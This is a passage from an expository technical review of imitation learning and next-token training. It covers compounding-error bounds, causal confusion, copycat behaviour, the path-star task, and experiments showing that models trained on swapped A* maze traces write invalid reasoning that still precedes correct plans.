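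For years, the usual reading of these results was that cloning needs far more data on long tasks than interactive methods do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the objective J(θ) with a minus sign and therefore the way developers normally train language models. Suppose there are n traces, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the trainer chooses from a finite set of policies Π. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

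8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task affects the formula only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². With a million candidate policies, 10,000 traces and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4% of the maximum reward, whether a run takes 50 steps or 500.

The proof counts errors per trace instead of per step. The clone and the demonstrator go through the same states until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is acting. Logarithmic loss suits this way of counting because the log-probabilities of the actions in a trace add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of actions. The older analysis multiplies an error rate per step by T to get the chance of a disagreement, then by T again to get the resulting loss in performance. Foster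 and colleagues bound the chance of a disagreement directly. Their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n regardless of trace length, which removes one of the two factors of T.

The result rests on several assumptions. One is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. The query writer in Yao and colleagues' simulated shop doesn't meet this condition because it wasn't given earlier results. Another is that the policy's complexity doesn't grow with the length of the task. Using the same weights at every step, as a language model does, helps limit this growth but isn't always enough.

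The demonstrator must also always act the same way in the same state, which people don't do. When the demonstrator's choices vary at random, the upper bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, the number of traces needed grows with the square of their length, and even an interactive method can't avoid this. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

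Finally, training has to get close to the best possible loss over whole traces. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.99 at each of 50 steps, where a perfect clone would give it 1. Its log loss over the trace is about 0.50, and Foster and colleagues' bound for imperfect training is about half the maximum reward, up to a constant factor. That is the same order as the 25 out of 50 from the older analysis, so the two results don't conflict. A fixed error rate per step can still lose much of the reward on long tasks, but the error rate can fall with enough traces.

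Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural networks into new networks of the same architecture, so each clone could represent its demonstrator. With a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, increasing the run from 50 to 500 steps did not make the clones noticeably worse relative to their demonstrators. In a language-like test, a small transformer learned from another transformer's output to close nested brackets in the right order. Here, for a given number of traces, the clone did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer strings require. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation but indirect, since it shows only that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator network's weights grew with string length.

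Spencer and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the model can't represent the demonstrator exactly but the demonstrations cover every state the clone will reach. If the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, the extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε. With C = 5, u = 1 and the earlier numbers, this bound is 2.5 instead of 25. This is a theoretical reason to keep traces that contain mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did for desktop tasks, because a trace that recovers from a mistake covers states that a flawless trace leaves out. Spencer and colleagues also found that cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, because the model could represent the demonstrator in all of them. They argue that such benchmarks are too easy to reproduce the accumulation of errors that engineers see in real driving.

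### When the environment itself changes

All of these guarantees compare the clone with the demonstrator in the environment that produced the demonstrations. They account for the clone reaching unfamiliar states of that environment, but they don't apply if the environment works differently.

In the shopping example, the right product always ranks first, so the rule "click the first result" never disagrees with the demonstrator. Its ε is therefore zero, and so is the bound T²ε. The set of candidate policies can include both this rule and the intended procedure, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds equally for either. But the rule fails once someone shuffles the results. DAgger would distinguish the rule from the intended procedure only if the learner's own searches returned pages with the right product lower down, because otherwise the demonstrator would keep confirming the first result.

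### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A policy can also come to rely on a bad cue even when the demonstrations contain evidence against it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. If the driver holds the brake for 20 frames, the light is already on in about 19 of them, so the first network can predict braking very well from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, this network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the network brakes, so it may never start braking. The second network has to rely on what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian.

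This is why giving a cloned driver more information can make it worse. The extra input reflects the demonstrator's last action, which usually predicts the next one. Held-out recordings contain the same correlation, so a network that uses it does better on an ordinary test. The correlation breaks once the network's own actions control the light. The mouse pointer in Wang and colleagues' screen recordings was a similar cue, an effect of the person's decision to click.

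De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input in standard control tasks. In Atari games, for instance, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. Networks trained with and without the symbol had the same architecture and demonstrations, and all reached near-zero error on held-out examples. But the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network given the symbol played worse even though it predicted held-out actions better.

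They added that cue themselves, but they also cite an earlier driving experiment by another team, set in the realistic world of Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra information was the car's own recent path. The network with this history had a lower prediction error on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but when it drove, it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the network without the history, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, but the distance results also favored the network without the history.

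To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, with the rest hidden. Each of the 2^n subsets of n inputs is a hypothesis about what the demonstrator responded to. They then chose among the hypotheses using one of two kinds of intervention. One was to let the network act, find the states where the hypotheses disagreed most, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. The other was to run the network in the environment under different hypotheses and see which earned more reward.

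They report that the first method resolved the confusion with orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, because the questions only had to distinguish between a limited set of hypotheses. In addition to recorded traces, both methods need either a demonstrator who can answer questions or a reward. The inputs also have to come in separable pieces, and a screenshot of a web page does not.

Spencer and colleagues object to the word "causal" because the network in these experiments observes everything that affects the demonstrator's choice. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain cloning would therefore learn the right policy. They see the failure as distribution shift made worse by limited data or a limited model. Frames in which a driver starts braking with the light off contradict the light rule, and enough of them should keep the network from learning it. This fits de Haan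 and colleagues' finding that more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap. The two groups agree about what goes wrong on the road but differ on whether a trainer should first look for the misleading input or correct for the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and those the learner reaches.

### Repeating the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of this confusion, which they call the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. In a recording of 100 moments with one change of action, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right 99 times. When the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, which was to brake, so the car stays stopped after the light turns green. Wen and colleagues expect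 the problem when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can infer the previous action from its input. Two consecutive camera frames are often enough to infer it, even if the input doesn't include past actions.

The researchers cloned demonstrators in six simulated robot tasks, with two consecutive observations as input. For each clone and each demonstrator, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones were easier to predict than their demonstrators in all six tasks. For the simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the demonstrator. Clones that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators also tended to earn less reward. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the predictability or the failure came first, because a robot that has fallen over or never moved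 is easy to predict. But recordings of individual runs support the copycat explanation. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action instead of bending, and some running robots never left their resting position.

Wen and colleagues' remedy uses only the recorded demonstrations. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and they train the policy to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove what the policy needs to predict the next one, since the two are so similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the training doesn't push the policy to remove what the two actions have in common. They report large improvements across their tasks. Like the removal of the mouse pointer, the method requires the trainer to know already which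 cue to remove.

The robot results suggest what to test in language-model agents, but they don't establish whether those agents copy past actions too. The robot experiments used small networks that learned almost everything from their demonstrations, whereas a pretrained model already encodes a lot about web pages and instructions. Still, browsing traces can contain long runs of one action, such as scrolling, in which the previous action predicts the next. Adding past actions also slightly lowered the score of Yao and colleagues' shopping agent, as it would for an agent that copies them. Overfitting would lower the score too, but it would normally worsen predictions on held-out demonstrations, whereas copying improves them.

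### Cues from pooled datasets

A policy can also pick up a cue from how its builders assembled the data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), a study of robot policies trained on collections of separate datasets, traces shortcuts to low diversity within the datasets and fragmentation between them.

Suppose one laboratory records a robot picking up cups on a white table, and another records a robot opening drawers in front of a brick wall. Within each dataset the background never changes, so it has no predictive value. But a policy trained on both datasets together can predict the task from the background and ignore the spoken instruction. If asked to open a drawer beside the white table, it may reach for a cup. Adding data from a third laboratory with a different task and room wouldn't weaken this cue, but recording both tasks in both rooms would remove it. Collections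 of software traces could have the same problem, for example if all the spreadsheet tasks came from one annotator's computer, but that is an inference from the robot case.

### What the demonstrator knew

The model in the brake-light example receives too much information, but a different problem arises when the demonstrator acts on information that the model never receives. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The prize is equally often in either box, so a model trained only on the choices and their results learns that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

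As a prediction about the demonstrator, this is exactly right. If the model now acts by imitating, it opens a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. That inference works for the demonstrator's choices, which depended on the location, but the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues write the two cases as

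P(prize | a) = 1 and P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

The first is the chance of a prize after seeing the demonstrator take action a. In the second, "do" marks an action chosen without the hidden information, so the action leaves beliefs about the boxes unchanged. A model can learn from the results of its own actions, but it should not treat its choice of action as evidence about the boxes. Making this correction requires knowing which variables influenced the demonstrator, and the recorded actions and results alone aren't enough to determine that.

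More traces of the same kind can't solve the problem, because every one ends with a prize. Spencer and colleagues accept that the problem in this case is truly causal, and that cloning fails even with unlimited data. Corrections could help if the player is allowed to choose again. The original traces contain no frogs, but under DAgger the model would sometimes find one, and the demonstrator would then always label the other box as the right choice. The problem also disappears if the model's input reveals what the demonstrator knew, as a detailed enough shopping request might.

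The argument is mathematical and applies to any model that continues from its own output, including a language model. How often this matters in practice depends on what the traces leave out. In the simulated shop, the models received less of each page than people saw. A shopper might reject a product because of its photograph and buy the next one. A model trained on that trace would receive a record of the purchase but not of the shopper's check, and could learn that a product is probably suitable once someone has selected it.

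Written reasoning can introduce the same problem when its author already knows the answer, as Claude did when it added reasons to Wang and colleagues' desktop traces. An agent trained on those traces has to write its reason before it knows the right action. If it writes that the right setting is under "Display", it may then treat its own guess as though it came from someone who knew.

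## Experiments with small models on tasks whose algorithm is known

A person's browsing trace doesn't record the procedure the person followed, so nobody can measure exactly how far a trained model departs from it. Some researchers therefore generate training data with a program. They know the algorithm because they wrote it, and they can generate unlimited new problems, including ones where the algorithm and a suspected shortcut give different answers. They often train small networks from scratch, so that the generated data is the only source of information about the task.

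### Tracking a state with few layers

The parity task that Liu and colleagues used is the simplest member of a large family. A finite-state automaton is an imaginary machine that is always in one of a limited number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and the new symbol together determine its next state:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the symbol at that step, and δ is the machine's table of rules. The parity machine's states are even and odd. For the string 101101, starting from even, switching state at each 1 and counting the 1s work out like this:

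| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State, step by step | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
| Running total of 1s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the remainder after dividing the total by 2, and it agrees with the step-by-step states everywhere (1 means odd).

The difference affects how many layers a transformer needs. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes all the symbols at once through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position combine information from earlier positions. One layer is enough for parity, because a single attention operation can compute the sums for every position at once and the rest of the layer can turn each total into a remainder. If each layer instead carried out one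 step of the automaton, a string of T symbols would need T layers.

Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T, the number of input symbols. Their most general theorem is that every finite-state automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers is proportional to log T. In the proof, each symbol is an instruction for changing the state. Two instructions in a row combine into one ("switch" then "switch" is "leave alone"), so one layer can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, the next layer can merge the results, and so on. Eight symbols take three rounds of merging, and 100 take seven.

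Many automata need even fewer layers. If an automaton breaks down into counters that wrap around, as parity does, and memory cells that can be overwritten, the number of layers doesn't depend on T. A network needs only two layers to track a robot moving left and right in a corridor with a wall at each end. It finds the last time the robot was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. Other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they change places, have no solution with a fixed number of layers unless two classes of computation that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

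These constructions are exact: a network with the right weights gives the automaton's true state for every string of the length it covers.

The proofs don't guarantee that training will find such weights. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using fresh random strings of 100 symbols. Even 16 layers are too few to carry out 100 steps at one step per layer, and the networks can't have memorised the strings, because training included at most a million of the more than 10^30 possible ones. For all 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of states right on new strings. Reaching that accuracy took two layers for parity and 13 for the automaton with five objects. Typical runs did worse, and the median two-layer network got only 83% of parity states right.

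The trained networks were less reliable than the constructions, as the parity results with unusual shares of 1s showed. They also got much worse on strings longer than 100 symbols, partly because training hadn't covered the later positions. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but didn't solve the problem. This would make sense if the parity networks count the 1s first, because a random string of 200 symbols contains about 100 of them, a total that hardly ever came up in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, stayed at 100% accuracy both on longer strings and on strings with unusual shares of 1s.

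On the task with five objects, the transformers could fail to find a good solution when only a few of the intermediate states were labeled during training, while the LSTM did well with every amount of labeling the researchers tried.

Liu and colleagues fixed the failures on shifted and longer strings by training a transformer to write out each state before computing the next, and by giving it a bias towards recent text. The model then needs only the last written state and the next symbol, which are the inputs to δ, and it kept perfect accuracy on both kinds of string. The training data were demonstration traces produced by a program, so here imitating written steps taught the intended procedure. However, the steps may not account for all of the improvement, since the bias was added too. The method is also slower, because the model has to produce one state at a time.

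### The path-star task

In parity with written steps, working out each step from the previous one is the intended procedure. The star-shaped graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan turn the same habit into a problem. Here is a small one, with three arms:

```
         ┌──> 12 ──>  7 ──> 31
  50 ────┼──>  3 ──> 44 ──> 18
         └──> 26 ──>  9 ──> 60
```

The model receives the drawing's connections as a shuffled list (44→18, 50→26, 12→7, 50→3, 9→60, 7→31, 50→12, 3→44, 26→9), followed by the start, 50, and the goal, 18. It has to write the path 50, 3, 44, 18.

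A person can solve this by working backwards. Only one connection leads into 18, and it comes from 44. Only one leads into 44, and it comes from 3, which is next to the start. The path is now complete and only needs writing out in the opposite order. But teacher forcing puts the earlier correct nodes in the input, so most of the answer requires much less:

| Node to predict | Correct node just before it | What is enough to predict it |
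|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Tracing back from 18 through 44 |
| 44 | 3 | Finding the connection that starts at 3 |
| 18 | 44 | Finding the connection that starts at 44 |

Once a network has learned to look up the next connection, it makes no errors on 44 and 18, so only errors on the first node can still train it to search backward. A network that guesses among the three arms gets a third of paths right, or 1/d with d arms.

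The backward search is simple, but the first node alone isn't enough to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that the network must get several lookups right before it gains anything. If it had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and one with three correct steps would score no better than a random one. They acknowledge that the argument depends on its assumptions. A network inclined to use the same operation at every step would have only ten possibilities to try.

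### Testing the explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different design, from scratch. They also trained GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already pretrained on web text. They trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on graphs of the same shape. All three networks got about 49% of new paths right on graphs with two arms, 19% to 20% on graphs with five, and 8% to 10% on graphs with ten.

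To check for copying, the researchers supplied a random first node for the answer. In the drawn example, the answer might start with 26 although the goal is 18. A network that only looks up connections would then continue with 9 and 60. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the connections from the supplied node at least 95% of the time, regardless of the goal.

A further test showed that the small transformer's failures came from its choice of the first node, not from the accumulation of errors that Ross and Bagnell studied. When given the correct first node, it completed the path almost every time, even when paths were 40 nodes long.

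Copying could also have hurt by drawing the network into a bad solution that it then couldn't leave. To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to write only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy. It still performed at chance, which suggests that the first node is hard to learn even without copying. This supports their view that copying does harm by using up the training signal from the rest of the path.

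They then tried two ways of restoring that signal. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal to the start, so it can find each node with a simple lookup. In teacherless training, the input contains a meaningless placeholder instead of each earlier correct node, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph and the goal. The results below show the percentage of new paths that GPT-2 Large got entirely right. Path length includes the start.

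| Graph | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

When teacherless training worked, the model learned the later nodes of the path first, as one would expect if it was working back from the goal. In most of the failures, the model couldn't fit even its training data. With teacherless training, the small transformer solved only the easiest graph and Mamba solved none. Taking away the copied nodes therefore removes an easy wrong solution but also makes the training task much harder.

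Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the pattern in three-digit addition. A small transformer needed fewer examples to learn the task with teacherless training than with standard training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits of the answer in reverse. They couldn't say exactly what the model was copying in this task. They conjecture that models trained on novels would learn to resolve a plot from its earlier events without learning to plan those events, but they did not test this.

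### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that next-token training itself caused the failure. The main challenge to this conclusion is Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), which reproduced the failure and then changed the task piece by piece to find out what made it so hard.

One suspected cause was the shuffled order of the list. Most language models are "decoder-only", meaning they can use only the preceding tokens when they process a token. In the list above, 44→18 comes before 3→44, so the model reads the end of the arm before it can connect it to the beginning. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph, a small decoder-only model learned the task in every run with ordinary teacher forcing. But all the arms had the same length, so the model could find the first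 node by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal.

With fully shuffled connections, Frydenlund got better results by showing the network the same graph several times with different goals, which discourages it from tying the answer to accidental features of a graph. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole graph in both directions before it writes, then learned to solve graphs with three arms in 5 of 11 runs, again with teacher forcing. A model that reads everything in both directions succeeded in nearly every run once it had more layers, although its training hid parts of the answer, which made copying harder. The decoder-only model never succeeded. Frydenlund proved that weights that solve the task exist for this model, so training must have failed to find them.

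A year later, Frydenlund (2025) found ways to get decoder-only models past that obstacle in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Training on a constant supply of new graphs prevented overfitting, but the models still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. Adding any one of several small changes to the training was enough for them to solve small graphs. One change was to name a random node of the arm in the question instead of always naming its end, while still asking for the whole arm. In the drawn example, if the question names 3, the model already has the first node. If it names 44, the model needs one lookup backwards, and if it names 18, it needs two.

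This change leaves the earlier correct nodes in the input, so the model can still copy, but it learns the backward search anyway. Frydenlund concludes that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary as long as the training includes easier versions of the hard step. Training on paths of different lengths also worked, which fits this explanation. Another team had tried the random-node question and reported failure. Frydenlund found that only 3 of 20 runs succeeded under the original conditions, so a few unlucky runs could easily have hidden the effect.

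He also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, the models first had to list the first node of every arm with the node at its end, which requires no choice between arms. They learned which nodes were first and which were last, but they usually failed to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be joining separate connections into an arm.

Frydenlund largely agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan about what happens in the original experiment, where copying leaves the first node as the only useful training signal, but they disagree about how far the result extends. Frydenlund calls the conjecture about more complex planning tasks unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes make the task learnable. He has good evidence for this on small graphs. The original training data were unusually uniform, with every graph the same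 size and every goal at the end of an arm, whereas real demonstrations tend to include short tasks as well as long ones. But none of his methods kept working as graphs grew, and he tested no more than five arms. His models also trained on 100 million examples, far more than anyone collects from human demonstrators.

Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five arms and paths of length five, this was the only method to reach perfect accuracy. Predicting the next four tokens exactly did not work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting two tokens at once leads very small transformers to reason backwards from the goal, and finds similar attention patterns in an eight-layer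 model on graphs of about the same size. Results on this task evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

The backward route also appears in models that don't write from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens in varying orders. Several of them solved the task almost perfectly, but only the orders that ran backwards from the goal gave a robust training signal.

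*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing and the usual architecture but added a hint to the training examples, a later node on the path that serves as a subgoal. Pretrained models trained this way solved graphs that ordinary training could not teach them to solve. On a graph with two arms and paths of length ten, one version succeeded when it had to generate the hint itself. This is perhaps the most useful of these results for someone preparing demonstrations, because it requires changing only the traces.

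### Near-perfect scores on one sampling of a task

A model that gives a single answer has no earlier steps to copy from, but it can still find a cue in how the problems were generated. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), by Honghua Zhang, Liunian Harold Li and colleagues, studied this with simple logic problems. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a statement, and asks whether the statement follows. For example, a problem might give the fact that Ann is kind, and the rules that kind people are calm and that people who are both calm and tall are brave. It doesn't follow that Ann is brave, because nothing establishes that she is tall. It would follow if there were also a rule that calm people are tall.

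Adding a rule can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "yes", and a model can do better than chance by counting rules. This cue comes from logic itself, not from a mistake in building the data, and it differs from the cues that other researchers plant to test whether models rely on them.

The researchers generated problems in two ways. In one, a program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the other, it first decided which statements would be true and then picked rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce the same problems, but with different frequencies. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, answered new problems almost perfectly when they came from the method used to generate its training problems, but did much worse on problems from the other method.

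The team had also constructed weights that would let BERT solve every problem in the space, so the model was large enough to carry out the correct procedure. That procedure gives the same answer to a problem regardless of how often each kind of problem appears. The fall in accuracy is therefore strong evidence that BERT had learned something else, though it doesn't show which cues BERT used. The researchers argue that it isn't feasible to remove all such cues from the training data at once.

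*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues, proposed a related account of how language models handle longer calculations. It describes a problem as a graph of intermediate results. To multiply 27 by 34, for instance, one multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, writes down the 8 and carries the 2, and later results build on these. The last digit of the answer, 918, depends only on the 7 and the 4, so a model can get that digit right after learning a small part of the calculation. The researchers suggest that models often answer by matching parts of a problem to parts they have seen in training, without a general method for combining them.

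Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems, including some with the working written out. The model was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. This decline alone doesn't establish that the model was matching fragments of calculations from its training data, because a model that used the right method but made occasional errors would also do worse on longer problems. The training data provides more specific evidence. When the model's answer was correct, more of the calculation behind it had appeared in training than when the answer was wrong.

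The GPT-3 and BERT scores are old and don't indicate how well current models multiply or reason. But the comparisons still apply to any model, because a correct procedure shouldn't depend on how often a kind of problem appeared in the model's training data.

### From small networks to pretrained models

The experiments with small networks don't establish how often training fails to produce the intended algorithm in large pretrained models, which already have knowledge and tendencies from pretraining.

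In the path-star experiments, the pretrained GPT-2 Large guessed the arm with standard training, just as the networks trained from scratch did, but with teacherless training it solved graphs that the small networks couldn't. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test larger models such as Llama 2, and they expect that a model might solve the task if its pretraining had included path-finding with written steps. Frydenlund avoided pretrained models to keep biases from natural data out of his results. He also notes that the nodes in his graphs are arbitrary labels. In a real task, a link called "Returns" gives some idea of where it leads, which could make it much easier to put the steps together.

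Large models can also usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. None of the path-star experiments above trained a frontier model, but a current one, given the drawn graph, would probably trace the path back from 18 in writing before answering. Reversed training showed that even small networks can learn this backward route when their training data include it. In the original task, the model has to choose an arm before the path shows which one is correct. Recorded clicks can present the same problem, since they leave out any comparing the demonstrator did beforehand.

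## Experiments that corrupt or alter the reasoning traces

Recorded clicks can leave out how the demonstrator compared the options. One remedy is to write the reasoning into the trace, but this teaches the intended procedure only if the model learns to get its answers by carrying out the written steps. Several research groups have tested whether models learn this by training them on corrupted or altered steps. If a model learns to carry out the steps, wrong steps should teach it a wrong method, and steps from an unrelated problem should teach it nothing useful. Shuffled steps should leave it unable to build each step on the last. A slow but correct method should work as well as a fast one, except that the model has to write more.

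Discussions of the results often mix up three claims. The first is that traces improve accuracy, which a trainer can test by training with and without them. The second is that the traces a model writes are valid, which requires checking every step. The third and strongest is that the model computes its answer through the written trace. A model could write a flawless derivation but get its answer some other way, or it could get its answer mostly through a trace that contains a mistake. A direct test of the third claim would change a step the model has written and see whether the answer changes to match. Most of the experiments here alter the training data instead. They show which features of a trace a model can do without, but a model trained without correct steps may work differently from one trained with them.

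Programs produced most of the traces in these experiments, and a language model produced nearly all the rest. None of the main results depends on human-written traces. The advantage of a program's trace is that another program can check its steps, because each step has an exact meaning.

### Traces of a maze search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. A path is correct if every move leads to a free neighbouring cell and the last move reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

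The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It keeps an "open" list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum, moves it to a "closed" list and adds the free cells next to it to the open list. The trace records each addition to either list. For example, if the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the start has g = 0 and h = 3. If the cell to its right is free, A* prints "create 2 3 c1 c2", where c1 and c2 mean that the cell has g = 1 and h = 2.

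A program checks a model's trace by replaying it with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if the model opens a wall or a cell that isn't adjacent, closes a cell that was never open, writes a malformed line or fails to reach the goal. It also rejects the trace if the plan given after it differs from the path the trace leads to.

Each network had the architecture of a small Qwen model, with about 380 million parameters, and was trained from random initial weights on 500,000 mazes. One training set contained mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The other contained mazes with randomly placed walls, as in the earlier Searchformer project, and these can have loops. Valmeekam and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators, three without loops (Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first) and two with loops.

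They then made "swapped" training sets by shuffling the traces among the problems. Every example kept its own maze and correct plan, but the trace between them recorded a search of some other maze. The table gives the percentage of correct plans and, in brackets, the percentage of those plans that followed a valid trace. The bracketed percentage was zero throughout for the swapped models.

| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, no traces | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
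|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

Traces helped accuracy, since the network without them solved only 10% of new Wilson mazes. But the swapped traces helped about as much as the correct ones, and they helped more on mazes with loops. The advantage of the swapped traces on Searchformer-style training mazes persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different initial weights.

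Valmeekam and colleagues describe a pronounced lack of correlation between correct plans and valid traces. That seems too strong for the networks trained on correct traces, where the two were closely but not perfectly linked. Between 81% and 98% of these networks' correct plans followed a valid trace. Pooled over the five test sets, the published figures also imply that a trace with an error led to a correct plan only about 3% of the time for the Wilson network and 10% for the other. Many of the faulty traces were malformed text, and some ran on to the length limit without reaching a plan.

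The link between correct plans and valid traces was weaker on harder problems. In a separate experiment, the training traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, the network solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct plans followed valid traces. When the A* search took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the network solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct plans followed valid traces. A network that had learned A* would also make more errors on longer searches, but those errors should usually invalidate the plan as well as the trace.

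### What an irrelevant trace can contribute

If a network was trained on swapped traces, the trace it writes can't be the computation that produces its plan for solving the maze, at least when read as a search. In 59% of responses, the Wilson version's first error was to close a cell it had never opened, usually because it had started from the wrong place, and in 31% it walked into a wall of the actual maze.

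The trace might still help in other ways. A search of another maze contains general facts about grids, such as which coordinates are adjacent. It also gives the network thousands of extra positions at which to process the maze internally before it writes the plan. Training another network on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens work like additions to a prompt that happen to make the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand them.

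The consistency of the traces seems to matter. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces began to rise, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Mixtures may have done worst because a network that receives relevant traces in some examples and irrelevant ones in others can't rely on the traces or learn to ignore them.

Further RL training that rewarded only the plan raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. The accuracy of the network trained on correct Searchformer-style traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that kind, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. RL doesn't always reduce validity, since the Wilson network's traces stayed valid on mazes like those it was trained on.

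Results differed for a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences. When fine-tuned without traces, it solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes and 78.2% of depth-first ones. Correct traces raised the depth-first score to 99.3%, while swapped traces lowered it slightly, to 76.6%. On loop-free mazes, every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, but the benefit of irrelevant traces had almost disappeared. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included maze problems, in which case the model needed only to learn the answer format.

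### Arithmetic problems with a known derivation

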